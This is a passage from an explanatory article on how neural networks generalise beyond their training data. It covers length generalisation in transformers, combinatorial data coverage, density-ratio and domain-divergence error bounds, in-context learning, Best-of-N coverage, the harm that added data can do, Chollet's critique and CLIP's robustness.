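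The researchers then increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images but kept the number of training steps about the same. They tested these models on a narrower set of values outside the training range, so the percentages are higher than in the table. Accuracy went from 77.6% to 80.4% for size, from 67.7% to 73.5% for position and from 81.2% to 64.2% for rotation, all within the variation between seeds. Count stayed near 14%, but this is weak evidence because a comparable count model drew only 54.7% of its training counts correctly. The additional images repeated the same values, much like extra points between −2 and 2. The number of distinct values did seem to matter. Three rotation models, each trained on a different range with angles 30° apart instead of 1°, scored only 8.2% to 14.7% outside that range.

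Accuracy depended heavily on how the size was encoded. The standard models multiply the number by learned weights, which preserves the order of the sizes. When Sethi and colleagues encoded it with sine and cosine waves instead, accuracy on sizes outside the training range dropped from 51.5% to 7.1%. Another version replaced the number with a sentence stating the size, which CLIP's text encoder converted into numbers. That model still drew every trained size correctly, but its accuracy on the sizes in between was only 13.3%, so it seems to have treated the sentences as unrelated labels.

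No design was best at everything. An older architecture, the U-Net, reached 79.6% on new counts but 11.2% on new rotations. A model 14 times larger did better on average with count and position, but no better with size or rotation.

Sethi and colleagues also prompted eight publicly available text-to-image models for red circles and arrows on a white background. None followed the requested size. The best model, FLUX.2 klein, placed 89.4% of objects in the right cell of a three-by-three grid but drew the right number of circles only 58% of the time. The researchers did not control which values the models had seen in training, so these results do not test extrapolation. They do show that broad training on web images does not guarantee control over even a simple property like size, possibly because captions rarely mention it.

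### Longer inputs

Sequence length can also exceed its training range, and handling sequences longer than those in training is called *length generalisation*. Current language models are *transformers*, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their central operation, *attention*, scores every token, converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the information at each token. Attention alone ignores word order, so designers add a *position encoding*. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) describes length generalisation as a sharp test of whether a transformer has learned an algorithm or a shortcut that works only at certain lengths.

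One kind of encoding assigns a separate learned list of numbers to each position, so a model trained on sequences of up to 16 tokens has learned nothing about position 17. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested this with a small transformer whose task was to output, at each position, the token three places back. Its accuracy on sequences of 48 tokens was 37%, because it was right at the first 16 positions, a third of the total, and no better than chance at the others. A model with *rotary* encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, scored 100%, because that distance is the same at every position in this task.

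A relative encoding does not help if longer inputs require longer distances. To reverse a string, a model copies the token one place back, then three places back, then five, and so on. A string of 48 tokens needs distances of up to 95, but a model trained on strings of 16 has used none above 31. *A Positional Realizability Theory* proves that, for a single unit of attention, a relative encoding transfers exactly only if the required distance settles on one value for nearly all positions.

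In some tasks, a model can find the right token by content rather than by position. To copy a string, it can find the token it has just written in the original string and output the one that follows. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) cites experiments in which transformers copied strings longer than those in training if no token occurred twice, but failed if tokens repeated. In "a b a c", both b and c follow an a, so the last token written does not always determine the next one.

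Long inputs also dilute attention. Each token's weight is proportional to *e* raised to its score. If the right token scores 5 higher than every other token, its share of the weight in an input of *n* tokens is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 91% for 16 tokens and 13% for 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the information the model needs is still in the input, but most of the weighted average comes from other tokens.

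Some long problems also need more steps of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing a token. Writing down intermediate results removes this limit in principle, because each written token allows another pass through the layers. But errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all the steps are right about 90% of the time in a ten-step solution and about 37% of the time in a hundred-step solution.

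In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a sequence of operations, such as sorting letters, to a string and write out every intermediate result. The models were nearly perfect on new sequences with the same number of operations as in training, but got worse as the number moved further from the one used in training. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to operations appearing in positions, or next to other operations, that were rare in training.

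Recent work has fixed parts of the problem. One earlier remedy assigns position numbers from a much larger range to short training sequences, so that high numbers are no longer new to the network. This widens coverage without requiring long texts. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) adjusts the attention scores according to input length and changes the placement of *dropout*, a technique that randomly sets some of the network's internal numbers to zero during training. Earlier researchers had found that dropout badly harmed length generalisation on addition problems. The 2026 paper traces much of the harm to a mismatch that the conventional placement creates between training and use, and reports substantial gains from moving dropout, without training on longer sequences.

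Another option is to omit the position encoding altogether, and *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites support for this. A language model would still have some indirect information about order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. If longer examples are available, even a few may help. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which a few long training strings beat many short ones. It also cites evidence that rotary encoding can impair length generalisation, even though rotary encoding scored perfectly on the three-places-back task.

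*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers and found that different tasks need different encodings. Small transformers learned to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros and could do so for strings longer than those in training, which several theories had ruled out. On parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd, they failed to fit even the training data.

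Predictions that a task is hard proved more reliable than predictions that it is easy. Researchers often predict that a task is easy because someone has constructed suitable weights by hand, but training may not find those weights. Altabaa and colleagues also found that large pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained on one task, so none of these results can be applied directly to a commercial model.

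### How many examples combinations require

Suppose a scene has ten attributes, such as the object, its colour and the weather, and each attribute has ten possible values. There are then ten billion (10¹⁰) possible scenes. Photographing them all at one per second would take more than 300 years.

Ten photographs are enough to show every value once, if the first uses value 1 of every attribute, the second uses value 2, and so on. Showing every *pair* of values takes at least 100, because any two attributes have 10 × 10 pairs and each photograph contains one of them. Showing every triple takes at least 1,000. A real design may need somewhat more, but still far fewer than the ten billion possible combinations.

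The number of examples a network needs depends on what it learns from them. In the ten photographs, all the attributes change together, so a rule that uses only the colour fits as well as one that uses the object. If a network instead represented each scene as a sum, with one contribution from each attribute, 91 photographs could determine all ten billion scenes. These would be one starting scene, plus nine changes to each of the ten attributes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, proved that such additive representations allow perfect generalisation from few combinations. They found that training on more combinations pushes networks towards this structure, but more data alone does not. The pretrained image models DINO and CLIP appear to have this structure only in part, since they did better than chance on new combinations but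 were far from perfect.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, tested these designs on a simulated robot arm. The robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, giving 64 possible tasks. After training on four tasks that showed each object, container and button once, the robot succeeded on 0.4% of its attempts at other tasks. After training on 16 tasks chosen to include every pair of these elements exactly once, it succeeded on 78.2% of its attempts at the remaining 48. Training on all 64 tasks gave 78.6%, so adding the other 48 barely changed the success rate.

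The robot trained on four tasks had learned how to grasp, place and press, but not which words in an instruction determined which action. In its training data, the first object always went into the first container, so it had no way to learn which word referred to the object and which to the container. Wang and colleagues then gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success on the tasks outside the original four rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. Those tasks were no longer strictly unseen, but training a new robot on the same total number of demonstrations worked much less well, which supports the view that the first robot already had the skills before the extra demonstrations.

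Covering every pair will not be the right approach for every task. The three parts of this task were independent, and the researchers expect longer tasks to need some larger combinations as well. They also tested a task in which the robot had to put two objects into different containers, so the right place for the first object depended on the instruction for the second. Success on new tasks then depended on covering the specific pairs that constrained each other. Showing the robot one familiar step at a time did not solve this, because the first step alone lacked the information needed to choose a container. A developer therefore has to know which parts of a task interact.

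### When more data leads to recombination

In a task with four shapes and eight colours, Sethi and colleagues divided 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images among 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 shape-colour combinations. For a given total, accuracy on the missing combinations rose as training covered more combinations, even though each one then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. In a related experiment with up to eight shapes and sixteen colours, accuracy was about 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100% whenever it had appeared in six or more.

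Most other pairs of skills followed the same pattern, although those experiments also added images and training steps as the number of combinations grew. Combining shape with count was an exception. At the highest coverage, only 10% of the drawings had the right shape, mostly because neighbouring objects merged. Covering more combinations also did not prevent errors on values outside the training range. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour together, asking for an out-of-range position reduced accuracy on familiar shapes from 100% to 32% but did not affect colour.

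Training data for language tasks may need a specific kind of variety. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as the object of a sentence, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test used such phrases as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Accuracy was about 2%, and stayed there after the researchers added 60% more training sentences with the same structures but different words.

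They then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never the tested kind. Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone" raised accuracy to 16.8%, adjectives to 26.0%, relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") to 55.4% and plurals to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which do not vary the noun phrase, made little difference. Two invented kinds of noun phrase, using made-up words, brought accuracy to 92.4%. Plausibly, a network that sees only a few kinds of noun phrase can fit the data by learning where each kind goes, but when there are many kinds, it is easier to learn that any noun phrase can go in any noun-phrase position.

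Adding variety to a dataset of fixed size can reduce accuracy. In a second set of experiments, Moisio and colleagues tested whether a model could use a familiar verb in new contexts. When the data already contained many other verbs, adding 90 new kinds of verb phrase reduced accuracy from 93% to 76%, because there were fewer examples of each.

More data often brings more variety, as Moisio and colleagues note, which may explain why some researchers credit scale and others credit diversity. The 2025 paper *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, by Redhardt, Akram and Schug, emphasises scale in its title, but Pruthi and colleagues place it among studies that require the training data to include sufficiently varied combinations. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, because a larger dataset helps if it adds the right combinations but not if it only adds eight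 times as many drawings of the same circles. For the same reason, training agents on many different tasks should work better than repeating one task many times.

A standard test can hide a lack of variety in the training data. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained models to answer questions about computer-generated scenes. They kept the number of images at 40,000 but twice roughly halved the number of distinct objects in them. Accuracy on familiar objects rose because the task had become easier, while accuracy on new combinations of shape, size and material fell, in one case from 85.4% to 70.3% and then 55.4%. Anyone choosing a dataset by accuracy on familiar objects would have picked the one that produced the lowest accuracy on new combinations. Even a model given the true properties of every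 object, which did not have to recognise anything, lost accuracy on new combinations when its training data became too narrow.

A network's design can make up for some missing data. Kapl and colleagues compared ordinary image representations, which describe hundreds of small patches, with *object-centric* ones, which give each object its own list of numbers. The object-centric version was up to 12.3 points more accurate on new combinations when the question-answering network was small and the training data was moderately varied. The ordinary version was slightly better when the network was larger and the data more varied.

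How well a model recombines attributes also depends on its training objective and on how complete its labels are. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared image generators trained on the same limited set of attribute combinations. Those that predicted continuous numbers recombined the attributes much better than those that chose from a fixed list of image codes. When the researchers left each attribute out of the label 10% of the time, recombination usually failed. Web captions omit far more than that, so a collection of web images can contain a combination without giving a model the information it needs to separate the attributes.

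### What benchmarks count as new

Two tests can both use "unseen combinations" and differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a classifier must recognise a small blue cube. The test is easier if it has trained on small blue spheres, which share two of the cube's three properties, than if no training object shares more than one. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) varied this overlap in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, training more than 5,000 image models on six datasets. Nearly every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none coped properly with property values absent from training. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the overlap. Earlier studies had used different amounts of overlap, so their scores are not comparable.

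Pruthi and colleagues found a less obvious problem, which they call *composition equivalence*. Two different sequences of operations can compute the same function. For example, taking the most frequent letter of a word and then sorting the result is the same as sorting the word and then taking its most frequent letter, because a single letter is already in order. A benchmark that trains on one sequence and tests on the other is testing a function the model was trained on, even though the combination is new.

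The researchers trained transformers to output only the final answer, without intermediate steps. Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence computed the same function as a training sequence, and 4% when none did. In another experiment, each operation was a random substitution of letters, so different sequences almost never computed the same function. Accuracy was zero, even for sequences of two operations.

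The result depends on how strictly one defines "equivalent". In the 4% case, Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on as few as 1% of inputs. When they required agreement on 95%, accuracy on the supposedly new sequences was 84%, but these included many near-equivalents of sequences seen in training. A benchmark that removed only near-identical functions would have made the model appear to generalise well.

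They also looked for the effect in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, by having it predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Fine-tuning on some programs substantially improved accuracy on different programs that solved the same problems, but improved it only slightly on problems absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers could not control every difference between real programs, so equivalence may not account for the whole gap. Removing exact copies of the test programs from the training data would not have revealed the equivalence, since two solutions to the same problem can have quite different code.

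## The case for covering nearly the whole distribution

Most of the failures described so far occur where training data are thin or missing. The image generators drew circles well at the sizes in their training data, and the robot arm coped with new tasks once its training included every pair of elements. This suggests a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know which rule a network has learned:

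1. Networks are reliable on kinds of input that are plentiful in their training data.
2. A distribution shift therefore does harm only when it moves use towards inputs that are rare or absent in training.
3. Developers can find many of these inputs and collect or generate examples of them.
4. If they keep doing so, the remaining gaps will make up so small a share of use that failures there hardly matter.

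Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, describe the aim as a dataset so large and diverse that "nothing is out of distribution", but they immediately object that there will always be new tasks.

People who hold the coverage view often cite next-token prediction, the task of guessing the next word or piece of a word. They argue that because training on enough good examples worked there, it should work elsewhere in the limit of size and variety. The precedent is fair, since language models handle a huge range of text they weren't specifically prepared for. But developers usually measure next-token prediction on text from the same sources as the training text, so the precedent supports step 1 better than step 4. The argument also doesn't show how much data it takes to get close to the limit.

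### A bound from density ratios

Steps 1 and 2 can be stated exactly for covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes. Let ℓ(x) be a model's average loss on input x, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a classifier, this is the probability of a wrong answer. The *density ratio* of x is p_use(x)/p_train(x), or how many times more likely x is in use than in training. Call some set of inputs "covered", let C be the largest density ratio in that set, and let δ be the share of inputs in use that fall outside it.

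1. The error in use is the sum of p_use(x) · ℓ(x) over all inputs.
2. For a covered input, p_use(x) is at most C · p_train(x). All the covered inputs together therefore contribute at most C times the model's error on the training distribution.
3. For any other input, the loss is at most 1, so these inputs contribute at most δ.

Adding the two contributions gives the bound:

error in use ≤ C × error on the training distribution + δ

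Error on the training distribution here means error on fresh examples drawn from it, since a model can memorise the examples it trained on.

Inputs outside the training support have to count toward δ, because their density ratio is infinite. It can help to count very thinly covered inputs toward δ too. Suppose a kind of input makes up 1% of use but only one in a million training examples, and the model's error on the training distribution is 0.1%. If this kind counts as covered, C is 10,000 and the bound is 1,000%, which is useless. Counting it as uncovered lowers C to about 1 and the bound to 1.1%.

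The bound also shows that a model with high average accuracy can fail completely for some users. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate overall, questions about one country's tax law make up 0.1% of its training data, and an accountant uses it only for those questions. If all the model's errors are on tax questions, it is wrong every time the accountant uses it. The bound allows this because C is 1,000, and 1,000 × 0.1% is 100%. To guarantee the accountant 99% accuracy, the developer could raise overall accuracy to 99.999%, or keep it at 99.9% and raise the share of tax questions in training to 10%, which lowers C to 10.

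A dataset can therefore cover nearly all of what occurs, by total share, and still miss whole subjects. The rest of the data doesn't help someone who works in one of those subjects. Coverage has to be checked for each part of the distribution that matters to someone, and whether step 4 is realistic depends on how much it takes to fill in the rare parts.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a related result about how many training examples are enough. Their *weight ratio*, ρ, is the smallest value of a set's share of training divided by its share of use, among all sets of inputs that make up at least a share ε of use. If the learner fits its training examples perfectly and can represent the true rule, about 1/ρ times the usual number of examples guarantees an error below ε in use, apart from a logarithmic factor.

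For the accountant, ρ is 0.001, so the guarantee requires at least a thousand times as many examples as it would if they were all tax questions. Only one in a thousand of them is a tax question, so the developer still needs about as many tax questions as before, and the other 99.9% of the data contribute nothing to the guarantee. This is a worst case, because a real model may well learn something useful about one country's tax law from another's, which neither result takes into account. If ρ is zero, the theorem provides no guarantee, and Aaronson and colleagues think this is true of most cases that matter in practice.

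### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Density ratios are hard to measure for photographs or text, because almost no input occurs twice. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid the problem by considering only differences that could affect the classifiers a learner might choose. For any classifier in a class H, they prove:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½d + λ

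The quantity d is the *HΔH-divergence*. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of inputs in use, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on training inputs and error on inputs in use that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares the trained classifier, h, with the classifier that achieves λ, written h*:

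1. If h is wrong about an input in use, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. They disagree at most ½d more often in use than in training.
3. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these rates gives the bound. For example, suppose h is wrong on 2% of photographs, h* is wrong on 1% of photographs and 3% of sketches, and the rate at which any pair disagrees changes by at most 10 percentage points between photographs and sketches. Then h is wrong on at most 2 + 10 + (1 + 3) = 16% of sketches.

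A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training another classifier to tell training inputs from inputs seen in use. If it can't do better than guessing, the two distributions are close as far as classifiers of that kind can detect. Estimating λ requires labels for inputs seen in use. A large λ means that no single classifier in H works in both settings. This can happen when the same phrase calls for different labels, as "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

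When the training data come from several sources, there is a case for making those sources varied. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) derives an error bound in which one term depends on how closely some mixture of the sources can approximate the data in use. Diverse sources make a close match more likely. If the data in use are exactly such a mixture, the density ratio is also limited. For instance, if a model is trained on equal numbers of photographs and paintings and then used on 90% photographs and 10% paintings, C is at most 1.8.

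Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, go further and define data as OOD when they lie outside every mixture of the training distributions. These mixtures form a convex hull of distributions, whereas Balestriero and colleagues studied the convex hull of individual images. In one experiment, small networks learned to tell birds from cats in pictures that were upright or rotated by 60°. As the training set grew, errors fell steadily on test pictures with small rotations, but not reliably on those with large rotations.

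The smallest rotation in that test, 30°, doesn't occur in any mixture of upright and 60° pictures, so the networks did better at 30° than the theory guarantees. The researchers also found that training on examples that differ substantially from one another worked better than their baseline, particularly with large training sets. This agrees with the experiments on combinations, where variety helped but repetition did not.

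### Covering only the features that matter

Both bounds can fail where nobody would expect trouble. Aaronson and colleagues describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red. In use, that pixel is always yellow, so every picture lies outside the training support and δ is 1. The divergence is also as large as possible, because two classifiers can agree on every training picture and disagree on every picture in use. This happens when the second classifier matches the first except on pictures with a yellow corner, where it gives the opposite answer.

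An alternative is to assume that the answer depends on only a few features. Suppose there are *n* features, and the true rule and the learned rule each use at most *k* of them. Let A be the set of features that either rule uses. If A has the same distribution in training and in use, the learned rule's accuracy carries over, however much the other features change. The number of examples required is roughly (d + k log n)/ε, where d now measures how flexible a rule based on *k* features can be. The k log n term reflects not knowing in advance which features matter. It grows slowly with *n*, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it. If A has only approximately the same distribution, the number of examples required rises by a factor of about 1/ρ, with ρ now measured on A alone.

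This reduces what the data have to cover. A thousand yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, but if only ten of them are in A, there are 1,024 combinations to cover.

The guarantee is limited because A includes the features the *learned* rule uses. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass, the background is in A, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a cow on a beach. A preference for rules that use few features doesn't prevent such shortcuts, since "green means cow" uses only one. A developer can use the theorem to work out which shifts a given rule will survive, but it doesn't show that training will find a rule that survives the shifts that matter.

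Single pixels in a photograph mean little by themselves, so Aaronson and colleagues also consider *subspace juntas*, which are rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, like the sums that the first layer of a neural network computes. The same kind of guarantee holds if the distribution of those sums stays the same. However, for the broad family of such rules that they analyse, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to *n* instead of its logarithm.

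An experiment with US census data illustrates the idea. Researchers trained a simple linear classifier on data from about 65,000 Californians to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on about 16,000 other Californians and 59,000 Texans. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 columns of data the classifier used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on other Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
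|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Someone choosing by accuracy in California would have no reason to prefer 102 columns to 702, but the difference in Texas was 9.5 points. The researchers call this an association, and it doesn't test their theorem directly because they don't know which features determine income. How they prepared the data may also have contributed to the difference, since they set categories that occurred only in California to zero for every Texan.

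### When breadth changes what a model learns

The density-ratio bound assumes that data in one region carry no information about any other. Goddard and colleagues found that a small transformer can do much better than this bound if its training range is wide enough. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each task was a list of ten hidden coefficients. The prompt gave up to 50 inputs, each a list of ten numbers, with their outputs. To get an output, each input number was multiplied by its matching coefficient and the results were added. The model had to predict the output for one more input.

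The ten coefficients of a task define a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers picked a central direction and trained 12 models, each on tasks within a certain angle of it. The narrowest range was 15° and the widest was 180°, which includes every direction.

With ranges below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks inside the range. Above about 120°, they did roughly equally well in all directions, including almost exactly opposite the centre of the range. Adding noise to the outputs moved this threshold to about 135°. The threshold stayed near 120° when tasks had as few as three coefficients and when models had two, three or ten layers.

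Directions outside the range had zero probability in training, so δ is 1 on those tasks and the density-ratio bound gives no guarantee. A perfect statistician who assumed that every task came from the training range would also fail on them, because they would choose the nearest direction inside that range. The broadly trained models behaved more like least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear rule, which works in any direction. The narrowly trained models had learned something more specialised, which beat least squares on tasks in their own range when prompts were short.

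The models saw more of the space than a range of 120° might suggest. That range includes 75% of directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, where most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The threshold was nearly the same in both cases, so the share of directions covered does not seem to determine it. In both, the models still generalised from most of the space to the rest, as a supporter of coverage would hope.

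The range also had to contain enough separate tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. With few tasks spread over a wide range, the models memorised them and did badly even on new tasks inside the range. Goddard and colleagues also cite other researchers' experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution, the kind of rule changed, or new tasks were perpendicular to all the training tasks.

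Besides the range of tasks in a dataset, it matters how often the unusual ones appear. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares training distributions with the same centre and variance but different *tails*, the amounts of probability far from the centre. Its analysis assumes an ideal predictor that has perfectly learned π, the training distribution over tasks. After the predictor sees T examples of a new task θ in the prompt, the main term in the bound on its error is proportional to log(1/π(θ))/T.

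For example, if a task is described by one number that lies ten standard deviations from the centre, log(1/π) is about 51 under a normal distribution but about 10 under a heavy-tailed alternative (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). With the heavy-tailed distribution, the predictor therefore needs about a fifth as many examples to reach the same bound. Rarity also matters much less here than under the density-ratio bound, because making a task a thousand times rarer adds only about 7 to log(1/π) but multiplies C by a thousand.

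The formula assumes that the model has already learned the ideal predictor, which is harder to learn when the tails are heavy. Azizian and Hasan prove a second bound, on the gap between performance on the training tasks and on new ones. This bound grows as the tails get heavier and shrinks as the number of training tasks increases. Their experiments with transformers showed both effects. With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error on test tasks near the centre, and the heavier-tailed distributions did better on tasks far from it. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. A developer who adds unusual tasks may therefore lose some accuracy on the usual ones, and needs many training tasks to make that loss worthwhile.

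### Coverage of good answers

In research on language models, "coverage" can also mean the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers, as it does in *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Developers depend on this probability after pretraining. In *Best-of-N* sampling, the model produces N answers to the same prompt and a scoring program keeps the best. If the model gives a correct answer with probability 1%, then 100 attempts include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and 500 attempts do so 99% of the time. If the probability is one in a million, 500 attempts almost never succeed. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, since it can reward only answers that the model produces.

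The formal definition also uses a density ratio, this time between the data and the model. Let π(y | x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the data, and let π̂(y | x) be the model's probability of giving it. The *coverage profile* at N is the share of the data's answers for which π/π̂ is at least N. The model gives these answers at least N times too rarely, so a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works well if and only if the coverage profile is low.

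Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. It depends on the average of log(π/π̂), whereas Best-of-N depends on how often the ratio π/π̂ is very large. Suppose model A makes every answer in the data 10 times too rare, while model B gives 90% of them the right probability and makes the other 10% a million times too rare. The average log ratio is 2.3 for A and 1.4 for B, so B has the better loss. But with a few dozen attempts, A will usually find any given answer, while B will almost never find any of the 10% that it makes too rare.

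In the researchers' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the average kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. But their main theoretical result is a proof that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage with less data than it needs for a good average, and that coverage, unlike the average, doesn't have to get worse as answers get longer.

Models still need broad training data. Chen and colleagues assume that the data already include good answers to the task of interest, and write that there is otherwise "little hope" of the model covering them. Their definition also uses the same distribution of prompts throughout, so it doesn't address unfamiliar kinds of prompts. But it does lower the standard for success in the coverage argument. If a program can check the answers, pretraining only has to make a correct one reasonably likely, and sampling or reinforcement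 learning can then find it.

### When added data does harm

The coverage argument takes for granted that data added for one purpose will not spoil performance on another. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-distribution Data*, show that it can. The reason is a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose you want to estimate an average from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and someone offers you more measurements from an instrument that reads 0.16 too high. Extra measurements reduce the random error but pull the estimate upwards:

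| Biased measurements added | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 |
| 24 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.0114 |
| 1,000 | 0.0221 |

De Silva and colleagues derived the same pattern for a simple classifier. With 100 examples from the target task, error on that task was lowest when they added 28 examples from a shifted task, and rose if they added more. They then trained small image networks to tell birds from cats, mixing upright pictures with rotated ones. Adding more slightly rotated pictures kept reducing the error on upright pictures. When the rotation was 60° or 135°, adding a few rotated pictures helped, but the error was higher with 20 rotated pictures for every upright one than with fewer.

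A developer who knows which examples are off-target can avoid this harm by giving them less weight. Ben-David and colleagues had already analysed a training objective of the form α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (error on the other data), where α sets how much the target counts. De Silva and colleagues searched for the best α in each of several tasks and found that it was always close to 1 but never equal to it, so the other data always helped at least a little when weighted correctly. When the learner could not tell which examples were off-target, neither adding altered copies of the pictures nor pretraining eliminated the harm.

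These networks were tiny by current standards, and some of the experiments used only 10 target pictures per class. A large model has more room to learn several kinds of data without compromising between them, and a label such as "cosmetics" or "software" can remove an outright conflict. So the result is a reason to be careful about proportions more than a case against breadth. Still, a developer can't simply add everything and expect each use to improve.

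### Skill without the ability to handle novelty

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, has a more basic objection. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that if the task is fixed, engineers can "buy" skill by adding data without making the system any better at generalising. His example is nearest-neighbour search, which stores past situations and copies whatever worked in the most similar one. With nearly unlimited data, it could play a video game at a superhuman level, but it would need new data after a small rule change that a person would adjust to at once. Chollet calls success close to the training data *local generalisation*. He considers intelligence to be the efficiency with which a system turns limited experience into competence in new situations, and more coverage doesn't improve that efficiency.

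Chollet also gives an example of step 3 of the coverage argument. For some months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. Developers fixed that prompt. Chollet estimates that more than 25,000 people are employed full time to review such failures and write better answers. He calls the work "whack-a-mole", since small changes to a corrected prompt could bring the error back.

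Supporters of coverage can accept the nearest-neighbour example and still say it doesn't matter for their purposes. Someone who wants a reliable translator or tax adviser needs low error on the inputs that turn up, and the density-ratio bound applies even to a lookup table. Chollet's distinction matters when the rules change or the cases are too varied to collect. A model limited to local generalisation also needs dense data everywhere, which can be impossible to collect when inputs combine in many ways.

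Second, broad training need not produce anything like a lookup table. Goddard and colleagues found that models trained on a wide range of tasks learned a method that also worked outside that range, while models trained on a narrow range did not. Chollet's picture of a trained network as a database that interpolates between stored items fits the narrow models much better than the broad ones. However, all of the tasks were linear, so the method that training rewarded also worked in the directions missing from the training data.

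Chollet himself thinks the situation changed in 2024. By his account, developers scaled up basic language models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% to about 10%. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length about each puzzle, scored 76%, and 88% with much more computation. He saw this as the first sign of real fluid intelligence in an AI model, and credits *test-time adaptation*, in which a system searches for a solution or adjusts itself while working on the problem. He added that o3 was very expensive to run and did far worse on the harder second version. These scores are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

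The remaining disagreement is about where the ability to adapt comes from. Chollet expects it to require something beyond fitting curves to data, such as searching over programs. A supporter of coverage can answer that adapting is itself a skill, which a model may learn from training on enough tasks that demand it. The training data would then have to cover the ways situations differ, which is a smaller job than covering the situations themselves.

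## How far web-scale data made image models robust

Image recognition allows a fairly direct test of the coverage argument, because researchers measured how classifiers coped with distribution shift before and after web-scale training data came into use. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, did much better on sketches, paintings and objects in odd positions than earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. Researchers have since argued over whether CLIP can handle kinds of pictures it hasn't seen before or did better because its training data included sketches, paintings and objects in odd positions.

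### Accuracy on the line

Even a small shift lowers accuracy. When researchers built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the original procedure, most ImageNet classifiers scored about 12 percentage points lower on it, although people do about equally well on both. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. Every model lost accuracy, but for many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, so a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on shifted data. In tests on CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest-neighbour search fell on the same line as modern networks.

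The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled with the *probit* transform, Φ⁻¹. This converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

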